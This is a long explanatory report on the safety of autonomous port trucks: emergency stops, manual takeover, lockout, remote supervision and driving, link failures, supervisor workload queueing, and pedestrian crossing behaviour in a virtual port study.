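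A supervisor who sees a fire, or several trucks behaving oddly, may need to stop many trucks at once. The stop command travels by radio and can get lost. Trucks should therefore run only while they receive a regular signal, as remote-controlled machines do, so that they stop if the supervisor ends the signal or the link breaks. Shortening the time a truck can run without a signal makes it stop sooner but causes more needless stops when reception briefly drops.

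Guy and colleagues advise sites to plan how they would stop all or part of their automated operations, and to make sure that staff know their roles. A port needs both a pause and an emergency stop. In a pause, the fleet management system stops reserving more road for the trucks, and each truck halts at the end of the stretch it has already been given. This can keep trucks off crossings, but some will drive on for many metres first. For immediate danger, the supervisor needs a command that reaches the trucks without passing through the fleet management system, which may have caused the problem.

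In ISO 13850, an emergency stop button's "span of control" is the machinery it stops. Each button on a quay needs a sign showing its span, since someone who presses a red button on a crane leg may well assume that it stops every truck in sight. Even a fleet-wide stop doesn't halt visiting lorries. Their drivers will keep moving among the stationary trucks, and may pull out around them, unless lights or staff stop them too.

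If a supervisor took two minutes to check the surroundings of each truck after an emergency stop, restarting 34 trucks would take 68 minutes. With ships waiting, people will be tempted to skip the checks. This is a good reason to divide the port into zones and stop only those that the danger requires.

### One controller at a time

Switching a truck out of self-driving mode changes whose commands it follows but doesn't move it. European Union rules call for a selector that locks in each position, with one mode per position, or another method, such as a personal code, that limits certain functions to certain operators. If a machine has several control positions, using one must disable the others, except for their stop controls. Once a mechanic has taken over a truck with a hand-held controller, the supervisor can still stop it but can't start or steer it.

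Handover to manual control is safest when the truck is stationary. The operator takes control, the truck drops its current job, and both a light on the truck and the supervisor's screen show the new mode. The fleet management system can no longer direct the truck, so it has to treat it like a visiting lorry and keep other trucks out of its way. Only the operator on the ground knows whether a colleague is still behind the trailer, so a supervisor shouldn't be able to take back control remotely.

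Some designers let the person and the software share control for a while. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, tested this on a five-metre research vessel. After an alert, an AI model chose a short, cautious manoeuvre, and an operator on shore could take over with a joystick. During the changeover, the vessel followed a mixture of the two:

command = (1 − α) × software + (0.5 + 0.5α) × operator

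Here α is 0 under automatic steering and rises to 1, full manual control, while the operator keeps using the joystick. Christensen and colleagues describe this as guaranteeing at least 50% human authority, but the software has more influence than the operator at first. If the software pushes fully forward and the operator pushes fully backward, the vessel initially still gets half the forward push. The two cancel out only when α reaches one third.

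That is tolerable at one knot, the vessel's speed after an alert. Christensen and colleagues also had a good reason not to just stop the vessel, since stopping isn't always possible or safe on water. A truck can nearly always stop, and a person who brakes should never have to outweigh the software first. If the joystick signal is lost during the changeover, the vessel returns to automatic control. A truck should stop instead, since the operator may have taken over because the software was wrong.

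In five runs on the water, operators needed a constant, explicit display of the current mode and of who had control. They also preferred short phrases to dense text. Five runs with one type of hazard can only suggest design requirements, but this need seems plausible. A port truck should also show its mode on the outside, because people next to it can't see the supervisor's screen.

### Moving a truck that has no cab

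The trucks that arrived at Felixstowe in November 2025 have no cab, according to Telematics Wire's *Autonomous truck fleet expands at UK's port of Felixstowe* (2025). As with Hong Kong's cabless trucks, staff can take over only with a hand-held controller or by remote driving, and must tow the truck if neither works.

A hand-held controller is the most convenient way to move a truck a few metres. European Union rules allow a machine controlled by a driver on foot to move only while the driver holds the control, and only at a speed that suits someone walking. If the driver trips and lets go, the truck stops. The design must also minimise the risk of the machine crushing its driver, which is a danger between two stacks of containers. The driver should walk beside or behind the truck, with a second person watching the far side.

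In a line of identical trucks, an operator could easily connect to the wrong one. The Regulation requires each remote control to identify its machine clearly and to affect only that machine. A supplier can also make the operator press a button on the truck before the controller will work. The controller usually has its own red stop button, which does nothing if the battery is flat. ISO 13850 requires measures, such as a button that lights up only when it works, to prevent people from confusing working stop buttons with inactive ones.

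A person beside the truck can also move it when its scanner has failed, which the law forbids a supervisor to do from a control room. Section 1.2.5 of Annex III allows a machine to operate with a protective device disabled if its manufacturer provides a special mode. This mode must disable all other modes, work only while the operator holds the control, keep the machine to reduced-risk conditions, and prevent anything that affects the sensors from triggering a dangerous movement. If the manufacturer can't meet all four conditions, the mode must activate other measures that keep the working area safe. A port should ask for such a mode before it buys a truck, because it may need one to get a damaged truck off someone.

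An operator can drive a truck remotely with nobody at the vehicle, provided its cameras and data link work. A truck that has lost its power or steering needs a tow, which is slow. The spring brakes hold the wheels until someone releases them. Releasing them leaves the truck with no brakes of its own, so the recovery vehicle needs a rigid tow bar and enough weight to hold both vehicles. On an electric truck, the turning wheels may drive the motor as a generator, so a mechanic may have to disconnect the motor before the tow. If a crane can reach the truck, it should remove the container first.

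Freeing a trapped person requires a quicker and gentler method than towing the truck. The Regulation requires a machine's instructions to cover, where relevant, the "immediate and gentle rescue of persons". If a wheel is resting on someone, this may mean lifting the truck with jacks or air bags instead of rolling it.

### Locking off the power

The emergency stop gives very little protection to a mechanic reaching into the steering, because the battery may still be connected and anyone passing can release the button. Repairs require lockout, in which the mechanic switches off each energy supply at an isolator, fits a personal padlock and keeps the key. If three mechanics are working on the truck, each fits a padlock to the isolator, and nobody can restore the power until all three have finished and removed theirs.

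European Union rules require clearly identified isolators for all energy sources, and the isolators must be lockable wherever reconnection could endanger someone. An electric truck may have a high-voltage battery for the motor, a low-voltage battery for the computers, compressed air, and springs under tension in the brakes. The mechanic should chock the wheels, wait for the voltage and air pressure to fall, and then try to start the truck to confirm that it is isolated.

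Telematics Wire reports that an automated system can swap the batteries of Felixstowe's newer trucks in under five minutes. Because the system can restore a truck's power without human help, a mechanic should lock out both the truck and the swap station before working on a truck there.

The Regulation lets some circuits stay live, provided the manufacturer takes special steps to protect people. The circuit that reports the truck's position is worth keeping live. If the truck disappeared from the fleet management system's map when the mechanic isolated it, the system might treat the space as empty, and the mechanic would depend on the lane closure and the other trucks' sensors for protection.

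Firefighters and paramedics won't have padlocks to lock out a truck. Guy and colleagues recommend that people at an incident be able to tell whether a vehicle is in automatic mode, has power and can move, and that they be able to deactivate it easily. They also advise giving emergency services technical information on request, such as where the power lines run. A port would do better to supply this information in advance and to put a diagram of the lines on the truck.

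### What the ADAPT trial measured

Huemer and colleagues recorded how often people had to step in while their forklift moved pallets between the ground and a lorry. They built the machine for construction sites but took the measurements at a single outdoor test site, over several days of sun, cloud and light rain. The forklift, which has no seat, stopped and showed an error light when it met a problem. A supervisor then either pressed a button on a safety remote to let it continue or used the remote to drive it manually before returning it to automatic mode.

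In 303 minutes of operation, the forklift loaded 84 pallets and spent 13 minutes under manual control. It needed 25 interventions, or 4.8 an hour, which is about one for every three pallets. Huemer and colleagues sorted these by the expertise each one required:

- An ordinary site worker could have dealt with most of them. More than two-thirds of all interventions came from the collision-avoidance system, and the person usually had only to check that the path was clear and press a button once.
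- About a quarter needed a trained forklift operator, to help with steering or with a pallet.
- One needed a robotics engineer, after the satellite positioning failed. It took 10 of the 13 minutes.

The other 24 interventions took about three minutes in total, or seven to eight seconds each. The average is therefore a poor guide to what a port should prepare for. A port needs somebody close by for frequent, trivial requests, and an engineer on call for the rare fault that nobody else can fix. In a large port, walking to the truck could take far longer than the intervention itself, unless a supervisor can deal with it by camera.

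Many of the collision warnings came near the edge of the forklift's map, where the safety margins were strict, and few involved a person in the way. Huemer and colleagues propose larger margins for people and moving objects, and smaller ones for fixed obstacles. This would reduce needless warnings, but it would also make safety depend on the forklift classifying each object correctly.

The forklift needed 5.9 interventions an hour in sunshine, 5.8 under cloud and only 2.5 in rain. Dust set off the collision avoidance on sunny days, and direct sunlight made the pallets harder to detect. But it rained for about a third of the trial, so the rain figure is based on roughly four interventions. The rain was also light, at no more than 2 mm an hour.

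A port can't apply the trial's overall rate to its own trucks, either. The trial recorded only 25 interventions, so the true rate for the same machine at the same site could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 7 an hour. The forklift also drove at no more than 6 km/h, pulled no trailer and shared its site with hardly any traffic. At 4.8 interventions an hour each, Felixstowe's 34 trucks would need about 160 an hour in total. No port could work like that for long, so port trucks presumably need help much less often, but the trial can't show how much less. The trial also counted how often people stepped in, which doesn't measure how many dangers the forklift missed.

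### When stepping in makes things worse

The case for overrides is much stronger for stopping a truck than for moving one. The usual argument is that people can correct a machine's mistakes, so another way to step in can only help. This is mostly true of stopping, since a needless stop usually causes a delay of a few minutes, but even a stop can do harm if it happens in the wrong place.

A fleet stop may halt a truck under a crane with a container hanging above it. If it stops only the trucks, the crane may keep lowering the container. The European Union's general rules require the stop controls of machines that work together to also stop related equipment that may be dangerous if it keeps running. But stopping the crane leaves the container in the air, so nobody can safely walk up to the truck to reset it. The stop should therefore halt automatic lowering but still let the crane operator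 land the container or lift it clear, slowly and under control. Nobody should approach the truck until that is done.

Guy and colleagues give the example of a closely spaced convoy, where an emergency stop by the lead vehicle could create further danger. A port truck that stops suddenly with a visiting lorry close behind it could create the same danger. This is a reason to prefer a controlled stop to an abrupt one when nobody is in immediate danger.

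A fleet stop can also harm the person it is meant to help. If a stevedore is lying injured in one row, stopping every truck in the port may leave one across the road the ambulance needs. A supervisor should stop the trucks around the casualty at once, then clear the emergency route before stopping the rest. A truck that has already stopped on the route is harder to move. At walking pace it could move its own length in about 10 seconds, but only if someone with a working controller is standing next to it.

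Confusion over mode is dangerous because a truck waiting for its next job can look exactly like one that a mechanic has made safe. The near miss with two haul trucks at the Australian mine shows how quickly a stationary truck can start moving. People can also make the opposite mistake. A supervisor may believe the operator on the ground has control, while the operator believes the truck is still driving itself and will brake for pedestrians. Both may then watch it roll towards someone without trying to stop it.

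An untrained person using the manual controls may do more damage than the fault that stopped the truck. A haulier stuck behind a stationary truck at the end of a long shift has good reason to move it, and could do so with a controller left on a charger. Steering from outside is harder than it looks because left and right are reversed when the operator faces the front of the truck, and the trailer cuts the corner on every turn. Guy and colleagues recommend training staff to anticipate when they may need to take control, and checking their competence before they start work. Ports should also lock the controllers away and record who takes one.

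Tight restrictions on who may move a truck manually can also cause delays. If the only authorised operator on a night shift is on the far side of the terminal, an ambulance blocked by a truck has to wait. Each shift needs enough authorised operators and charged controllers for one operator to reach any truck within a time the port has set in advance. Managers can test this by parking a truck across an emergency route at three in the morning, without warning the shift, and timing how long the shift takes to move it.

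## Remote supervision and remote driving

Most trucks that stop unexpectedly need someone to look at what is in the way and decide whether the truck can go on, rather than a mechanic or a tow. That person usually works in a control room, which may be a kilometre from the truck or in another country. The consultancy Haskoning's *Getting the most out of autonomous horizontal transport* lists remote operator stations among the changes a terminal has to make, because staff must handle the exceptions that the software can't.

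### What the supervisor sees

Muthakana and colleagues describe dashboards that combine the terminal's job queue with each truck's position, battery level and sensor condition. From the dashboard, staff can pause a truck, reroute it or assign it to a remote driver. Control rooms tend to divide the work among schedulers, remote drivers, safety officers and network engineers.

Nobody can usefully watch video from every truck. A supervisor who looked at 20 video feeds in turn, for two seconds each, would return to the same truck every 40 seconds, and at 25 km/h it could travel 278 metres in that time. The trucks therefore have to send alerts, which should reach the supervisor in order of urgency. A truck that has hit something comes first, and a truck stopped behind a plastic sheet comes well before one with a low battery.

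The quickest way for a supervisor to help a blocked truck is to approve a manoeuvre it has proposed, such as driving round a fallen twistlock. If the truck can't get past, the supervisor can give it a new route, which it drives by itself. Driving the truck remotely by video is the last resort, and European Union law treats anyone who does it as a driver, not a supervisor.

Robotaxi companies make a similar distinction. Waymo, the largest American operator, says its remote assistants give advice but don't steer or drive. Only a separate team that responds to crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

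Bad advice can still be dangerous if the vehicle follows it. Senator Markey's office questioned seven American companies in 2026, and all claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. The office cited a federal investigation of a Waymo incident that casts doubt on this claim. A port can test the same claim by putting a dummy in front of a truck and having remote staff advise the truck to proceed.

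### One call, from stop to restart

Suppose a twistlock has fallen off a trailer into the middle of a lane. A truck detects it and stops. The truck waits ten seconds before alerting the control room, because many obstacles are people or lorries that soon move away. The alert includes live video, the reason for the stop, and a proposal to pass the twistlock on the left, which would take the truck half a metre into the next lane.

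The supervisor opens the alert and looks for both the twistlock and any people nearby, since somebody may be about to walk out and pick it up. The supervisor also checks the map, although a visiting lorry may not appear on it. Once the supervisor approves, the fleet management system reserves the space in the next lane. The truck uses its own sensors to check that the way is clear, creeps past, returns to its lane and resumes its job. Its protective field stays active throughout, so the truck will stop again if someone steps out. Handling the alert has taken the supervisor about a minute.

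Someone still has to collect the twistlock. Otherwise every truck that uses the lane will send the supervisor a request, and the supervisor will have to approve the same manoeuvre each time.

Some trucks can't make even a small detour. Muthakana and colleagues report that in a pilot in the Dutch province of Zeeland, a driverless terminal tractor couldn't leave its programmed path to get round a small obstacle, so an operator had to take the wheel or remove the obstacle. Before buying a truck, a port should ask whether it can steer round obstacles, because this determines how many calls for help can be resolved remotely with a click and how many need a person on site.

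### Too late to brake

A remote supervisor can't be the main protection against a collision. Suppose the video and the stop command together take 0.3 seconds to travel between the truck and the control room, and the supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to notice a danger and react. A truck at 25 km/h would travel 12.5 metres before it began to brake. Braking at 2.5 m/s² would take another 9.6 metres, for a total of about 22 metres. A truck that detected the danger itself and started braking after half a second would stop in about 13 metres.

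These values are illustrative, but the 0.3-second delay is realistic. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that its delay was about 150 milliseconds for control centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, The Verge reported. A faster network would make little difference, because even with no delay the truck would travel 10.4 metres while the supervisor reacted.

The calculation also assumes that the supervisor is already looking at the right truck. Guy and colleagues advise sites not to rely on people as a safeguard, because even someone who is present may not respond in time if their attention is elsewhere. Supervisors are much more useful against slower dangers, such as smoke from a battery, a loose strap trailing from a container, or a person wandering into a closed row.

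### Driving by video

A remote driver sits at a desk with screens and a steering wheel or joystick. The screens lack the natural depth cues that a driver in a cab uses to judge distance, and Muthakana and colleagues report that this raises mental workload. The delay between steering and the truck's response also varies, so the truck may respond promptly to one turn of the wheel and late to the next. Remote drivers tend to steer too far and then correct.

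Low speed makes most of these problems manageable. At 6 km/h, the truck travels 3 metres during the same 1.8-second delay and stops in about 3.6 metres altogether. That speed is practical for getting round a badly parked trailer, but far too slow for a whole shift of container moves. The truck's own person detection should also stay on.

A remote driver who has just taken over needs time to find out where the truck is, what is behind it and how its trailer is angled. Guy and colleagues say the vehicle should allow enough time for this. The driver can take as long as necessary if the truck is stationary, which is another reason to hand over only after it has stopped. If the cameras can't show the ground beside the trailer wheels, someone should go and look before the truck moves.

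Each remote driver can steer only one truck at a time. Muthakana and colleagues conclude that joystick driving doesn't scale and that staff need simpler, higher-level commands to look after many vehicles. They also describe how a port could use extra remote drivers when a large ship arrives and the port briefly needs more transport. These drivers could work from anywhere with a good connection. Fernride, for example, controls vehicles at several sites from a remote-driving centre in Munich. But each port still needs trained people on site, because a remote driver can't go to a truck whose cameras have failed.

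Remote driving can also help improve the software. HHLA's *The road from teleoperation to full automation* explains that trucks can record manoeuvres and traffic situations for training a machine-learning system. HHLA, a Hamburg port company, runs the terminal at Muuga in Estonia where Fernride's trucks work. The recordings include drivers' mistakes, so someone has to select what the software learns from.

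### When the link fails

Supervision and remote driving depend on the radio link. Felixstowe's trucks use a private 5G network, according to Salisbury. A port with a private network has its own base stations and doesn't compete with the public for capacity, so it can prioritise the trucks' commands and video. Muthakana and colleagues put the running cost of one mast in such a network at about €50,000 a year.

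In an example from Guy and colleagues, a farm vehicle sends video to a control room over a public 4G network. A nearby music festival uses so much of the network's capacity that staff can no longer monitor the vehicle, and it has to stop for the whole weekend. Cruise ship passengers using their phones could cause the same problem at a port.

A private network doesn't solve every problem. 5G-Blueprint, a research project on remote-controlled transport, found that metal obstacles in ports can disrupt a 5G connection and a power cut can disable it. In its tests with barges, 4G and 5G had similar delays, but 5G gave a better picture. Muthakana and colleagues report that the project gained most from running parallel networks with several SIM cards.

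If two networks were each down for nine hours a year and failed independently, both would be down at once for about half a minute a year. They would fail together much more often if they shared a mast, a cable or a power supply. Cracknell lists gaps in connectivity among the obstacles to automation in British ports, so some ports may not yet have even one reliable network.

A "heartbeat" is a regular signal that confirms the link still works. Suppose there are ten heartbeats a second, one in a hundred is lost at random, and the truck stops after missing five in a row. A truck would then stop needlessly about once in 32 years, and a fleet of 34 about once a year. In practice, heartbeats are lost in groups when a truck passes behind a stack of steel containers, so needless stops would be far more common. Improving coverage behind the stacks is safer than letting trucks run longer without a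 heartbeat.

How long a truck should keep moving after losing its connection depends on who is driving. A truck under remote control should brake after about half a second, because it has lost its driver. A truck that is driving itself can continue slightly longer, since its own sensors and brakes still protect people. At 25 km/h, it would travel about 21 metres in three seconds, enough to clear a small junction before stopping, but it should never go beyond the road it has already reserved.

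A heartbeat can also arrive on time while the video is frozen or late. If the picture is two seconds old, a truck moving at 6 km/h is 3.3 metres ahead of where the remote driver sees it. Each video frame should therefore carry the time the camera took it, and the truck should stop if the pictures reaching the driver are too old.

A truck that loses its remote link should brake under control, turn on its hazard lights and stay where it is, whether the cause is a broken cable or a deliberate attack. It shouldn't set off again just because the signal has returned.

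### How many trucks one person can watch

The number of trucks one person can supervise depends mainly on how often the trucks call and how long each call takes. If each truck calls 1.5 times an hour and each call takes one minute, 20 trucks make 30 calls an hour and occupy a supervisor half the time. With 34 trucks, the number at Felixstowe in November 2025, the supervisor is busy 85% of the time. At 40 trucks, the calls would fill the whole hour.

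Waiting times rise much faster than the workload. In the simplest queueing model, calls arrive at random, handling times follow an exponential distribution (many short calls and a few long ones), and one supervisor takes them in order:

average wait = handling time × ρ/(1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the share of time the supervisor is busy. Going from 20 trucks to 34 increases the average wait from 1 minute to about 5.7 minutes, and the share of calls that wait more than ten minutes from about one in 300 to nearly one in five.

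*Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) makes the same assumptions as this model for remote supervisors of vehicles joining a motorway, and notes that an exponential distribution includes unrealistically short calls. The model also doesn't allow for the fact that a truck already waiting for help can't call again. Allowing for this reduces the average wait with 34 trucks to about 2.5 minutes.

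Very long calls have the opposite effect. In the ADAPT forklift trial, one fault took up most of the time people spent on manual control. If 95% of calls take half a minute and the other 5% take ten and a half minutes, the average call still takes one minute, but in the simple model the average wait with 20 trucks rises from 1 minute to 2.9 minutes. A supervisor should therefore pass any long problem to a colleague and go back to the queue.

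Adding a second supervisor helps far more than halving the workload would suggest, provided either can take any call:

| Trucks | Supervisors on duty | Share of time each is busy | Average wait in the simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 34 | 1 | 85% | 5.7 minutes |
| 34 | 2 | 43% | 13 seconds |
| 100 | 3 | 83% | 1.4 minutes |
| 100 | 4 | 63% | 13 seconds |

Sharing calls is better than giving each supervisor a separate group of trucks. With two supervisors and 68 trucks, callers would wait an average of 5.7 minutes if each supervisor looked after 34 trucks, but 2.6 minutes if they shared all 68. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) also found that one team covering three counties needed less staff than a separate team for each. The table also shows that the wait rises from 13 seconds to 1.4 minutes when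 one of four supervisors takes a break, so a port needs someone to cover breaks.

### When every truck calls at once

In the simple model, trucks call independently of one another, but a single fault can affect the whole fleet. In the Zeeland pilot, reflections from a very wet road could make the tractor detect obstacles that weren't there. If a rain shower did this to 34 trucks at once, one supervisor taking a minute for each would need 34 minutes to get them all moving, and a truck would wait an average of 16.5 minutes for its turn.

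On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion.

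San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled and that people had to retrieve vehicles manually at least 63 times. Robotaxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. The surge also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for the emergency services. A port's emergency number should therefore have its own staff, who don't also answer calls from trucks.

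Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. That seems right, since the cars were supposed to stop and request confirmation. Waymo had introduced these requests when its fleet was small and had not adapted them as the fleet grew.

Some of the robotaxis were blocking each other. Stanford CIS points out that staff may need to free certain vehicles before others, which is difficult if the system treats each vehicle separately. The same would happen in a single-lane row of containers, where helping the third truck is pointless until the first has moved. The fleet management system should group calls that have the same cause and show which truck to release first.

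Operators should not approve grouped calls all at once. Restarting 34 trucks with one click saves half an hour, but it leaves the ground around 33 of them unchecked. It is safer to deal with the cause, keep other trucks out of the area, and restart the stationary ones in order.

Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they request help less often, and has set up a system for prioritising problems. Fewer requests will shorten the queue, but the cars must then make more decisions by themselves. A port that makes the same change should first check how often the supervisor refused past requests.

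A port also cannot count on borrowing staff in a regional emergency. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) considers a case in which automated vehicles across a city suddenly need remote drivers. It estimates 147,000 requests but only 19,072 remote drivers in the United States.

### Ratios in use

Ports and their suppliers have so far reported ratios well below 34 trucks per person. When Fernride began driverless work at Muuga in July 2025, one person looked after three trucks, according to FreightWaves' *Fernride launches first driverless terminal tractor operations in Europe*. Fernride's chief executive, Hendrik Kramer, said there was a business case at four trucks per person, and the company aimed for six in 2026 and eight by 2027. Einride, a Swedish maker of driverless trucks, says only that it needs "less than one remote operator per vehicle", as Muthakana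 and colleagues report.

The number of vehicles per remote worker varies far more among robotaxis. Human Progress says China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, but has since loosened the rule. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis in February 2026, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is about 43 vehicles per assistant if the whole fleet is on the road.

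A port can't use Waymo's figure to justify assigning 43 trucks to each supervisor. Waymo's assistants don't drive, and Waymo says their interactions typically last only seconds. Axios reports that none of the seven companies in Senator Markey's inquiry disclosed how often remote staff step in. Without knowing how often staff are called and how long each call takes, a port can't tell from a ratio whether they are idle or overloaded.

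Savings also shrink quickly as each supervisor takes on more trucks. Staffing one desk around the clock takes about 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks. At four trucks per supervisor, 100 trucks would need 25 desks and about 105 people. At 20 trucks per supervisor, they would need five desks and 21 people. Going from 20 trucks per supervisor to 34 would save only two more desks, or about eight people, and would leave the remaining supervisors with hardly any spare time.

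### Loss of attention and routine approval

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people find it hard to supervise machines. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator with the rest, which are often the hardest. The operator must also watch for rare failures, but even a motivated person can't watch a screen effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Skills also fade without practice, so an operator who rarely takes over is poorly prepared to do so when the machine fails.

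After two quiet hours, a port supervisor may have to drive a loaded truck by video round a damaged trailer with people nearby. Guy and colleagues say that monitoring a vehicle instead of driving it makes people drowsier and less aware of what is going on, so they respond more slowly and less accurately. The logistics company DHL also expects remote operators to struggle to stay attentive over long periods, because of too little physical stimulation and too much information.

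Busy supervisors who approve the same request all day become careless in their checks, as Guy and colleagues warn in their example of overgrown bushes. Frequent false alarms have the same effect.

If one request in a thousand involved someone in danger, a supervisor with 34 trucks, handling about 400 requests in an eight-hour shift, would receive a dangerous one about every two and a half shifts, and it would look much like the others. The workload also discourages careful checking. Spending an extra ten seconds on each request would raise the share of the supervisor's time spent on requests from 85% to 99%, and the queue would become unmanageable. With 20 trucks, the share would rise only from 50% to 58%.

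Too little work may also be a problem. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared ways of controlling automated vehicles remotely at road works. Handling several requests in parallel was feasible within certain limits, and satisfaction was higher with two requests than with one. The acceptable number of requests depends partly on how long a vehicle can wait and whether a colleague can take over. The result concerns satisfaction rather than safety, but it is a reason not to assume that one truck per person is always best.

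### The suppliers' case for human help

Suppliers argue that keeping people involved makes driverless trucks practical in mixed traffic. Port Technology's *Human-Assisted Autonomy*, a January 2024 article by two Fernride managers, says that machines can't yet match people's ability to deal with the unexpected. If a lorry cuts in front of a driverless truck or a container falls in its path, a remote operator can help the truck through and then hand control back, so the port doesn't have to wait for software that can handle everything.

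The managers also argue that remote work takes drivers away from a dangerous yard and opens the job to people who couldn't do it before. They say their trucks cost about 75% less to buy than AGVs and point out that ports already run automated cranes with remote operators.

The argument is convincing about keeping containers moving, because a truck that can request help is more useful than one that stays stuck. Bainbridge's objections don't change that. But the managers go too far when they describe human oversight as an additional safety net for the automation. A remote supervisor can intervene when a problem develops over a minute, but not when a stevedore steps out ten metres ahead of the truck. The comparison with cranes is also weaker than it looks, because a crane operator usually concentrates on one lift at a time, while a truck supervisor has to switch among several vehicles with people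 all around them.

### Keeping supervisors alert

Guy and colleagues suggest having operators respond to simulated alerts, which keeps them active and shows whether they are paying attention. In a port, some of these alerts should be requests the supervisor ought to refuse, such as one with a recorded scene in which boots are just visible behind a wheel. If one call in fifty were a test, a supervisor with 20 trucks would get about five tests in an eight-hour shift. A wrong answer must never move a real truck, and managers should use the results to adjust workloads and training, or supervisors will put their effort into spotting the tests.

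The approval screen can also make careless clicking harder by having the supervisor mark the obstacle and confirm that each side of the truck is clear, rather than just click "proceed". This takes a few seconds more, so the port has to include that time when it decides how many trucks to assign to each supervisor.

Guy and colleagues also recommend shifts that suit the demands of the task, a way to hand vehicles to another operator when too many need help at once, and a plan for stopping the system if several failures happen together. They suggest that an automated system may need to check that its operator is present and ready before it continues. A port could apply the same principle to staffing, so that if a supervisor goes home ill and nobody can take over, the fleet management system sends some trucks to park until the remaining staff can cope.

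Supervisors need regular practice at driving by video because they will rarely do it otherwise. At Muuga, Fernride trains remote operators who are truck drivers and already know how a trailer behaves on a turn, but that knowledge will fade if they never drive. Muthakana and colleagues found few standard courses for remote operators, so a port will probably have to set its own test. An hour of practice a month in a simulator or an empty part of the yard would be a reasonable start.

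Removing the causes of calls helps more than any change to the screen. If staff collected fallen twistlocks and moved badly parked trailers promptly enough to cut calls from 1.5 to 1 per truck per hour, a supervisor with 34 trucks would be busy 57% of the time instead of 85%. In the simple model, the average wait would fall from 5.7 minutes to 1.3. The supervisor would also receive 17 fewer requests an hour, and so have fewer chances to approve one out of habit.

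## How workers and human drivers behave around the trucks

While a supervisor works through a queue of calls, people on the quay decide when to cross a lane, and visiting drivers decide when to pull out. An autonomous truck can't stop instantly, so if someone crosses or pulls out just in front of it, none of its onboard safeguards may be able to prevent a collision. There is little research on how people behave around these trucks. Of the two most relevant studies, both from 2026, one used a virtual port and the other a traffic simulation, so neither observed people at a working terminal.

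### Choosing a gap in a virtual port

Che, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Safety in Automated Ports*, had 33 people in virtual-reality headsets each cross a virtual road eight times. The road was 10 metres wide and ran between stacks of containers, and a line of 11 driverless trucks drove along it. The gaps between the trucks ranged from 3 to 8 seconds and mostly got longer, so people who waited usually had more time to cross. Participants had to let the first truck pass before they crossed.

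The eight scenes differed in weather (sun, rain or fog), time of day (day or night) and whether the view was clear or blocked. The trucks were either large (9.5 metres long and 4 metres wide) or small (5 metres by 2). In half the scenes, participants had 40 seconds to cross, with a visible countdown and a sound every ten seconds.

Che and colleagues recorded the gap each person accepted and how long they waited before stepping out. They also measured post-encroachment time, which is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there:

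post-encroachment time = t₂ − t₁

Here t₁ is when the first road user leaves a spot and t₂ is when the second reaches it. If a truck reaches a spot 1.5 seconds after a checker has left it, the post-encroachment time is 1.5 seconds.

The table shows the estimated effect of each condition on these measures. The statistical model separates the conditions and allows for differences between people. The first two columns appear to use a logarithmic scale, on which −0.135 means about 13% shorter. The third appears to be in seconds. Values in brackets are too uncertain to count as effects.

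| Condition | Accepted gap | Waiting time | Post-encroachment time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | −0.135 | −0.152 | (−0.163) |
| Large trucks | +0.114 | (+0.055) | (−0.449) |
| Rain | +0.119 | (+0.083) | (−0.121) |
| Fog | +0.091 | (+0.060) | (+0.371) |
| Night | +0.063 | (+0.041) | (−0.027) |
| Containers blocking the view | (+0.025) | +0.249 | −0.492 |

Participants waited for gaps about 12% longer when the trucks were large. A large vehicle seems to arrive sooner than a small one at the same speed, and people can see that it would do them more harm. But the extra caution may not have been enough. At 1.6 m/s, it takes 2.5 seconds to walk across the path of a 4-metre-wide truck, which is 1.25 seconds longer than for a 2-metre-wide one. Adding 12% to a five-second gap provides only 0.6 seconds more.

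When containers blocked the view, people waited about 28% longer but still finished with about half a second less to spare. The true loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to a full second. Waiting doesn't let people see past a stack. In fog, people know they can't see far and can allow for it, but a stack can hide a truck from someone who thinks the road is clear.

The lost half-second reflects both people's behaviour and the way Che and colleagues programmed the trucks. Where containers blocked the view, they reduced the trucks' sideways detection range to half the width of a truck, so the trucks braked later and reached the crossing sooner. This fairly represents a blind corner.

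The deadline changed people's choice of gap more than any other condition did, leading them to accept shorter gaps. Che and colleagues say that it also reduced post-encroachment time, but their model shows no clear effect. The shorter gaps are a concern even without that effect, and ports set many of the deadlines that make people hurry. Che and colleagues recommend building some slack into schedules. A port could start with the lashers who cross lanes while a ship waits to leave.

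Che and colleagues recruited their participants at a university, and none was a port worker. The 25 men and 8 women were 20 to 28 years old and mostly postgraduates. Nearly three-quarters had a background in shipping or transport, but that is not the same as years of crossing the same lane many times a shift. Such experience might make dockworkers better at judging gaps, or it might make them careless.

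A headset study also can't reproduce the fear of being hit, and these participants moved with handheld controllers instead of walking. Every truck was driverless, so the study can't show whether people treat such trucks differently from those with drivers. The scenes covered only eight of the 48 possible combinations of conditions, too few to show whether, for example, a deadline is more dangerous in fog. The trucks began braking only 5 to 9 metres from a person, depending on the light and weather. Che and colleagues based these distances on how far away participants could read a printed chart, which is a poor guide to what a truck with lidar can detect.

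### Fewer conflicts, but closer ones

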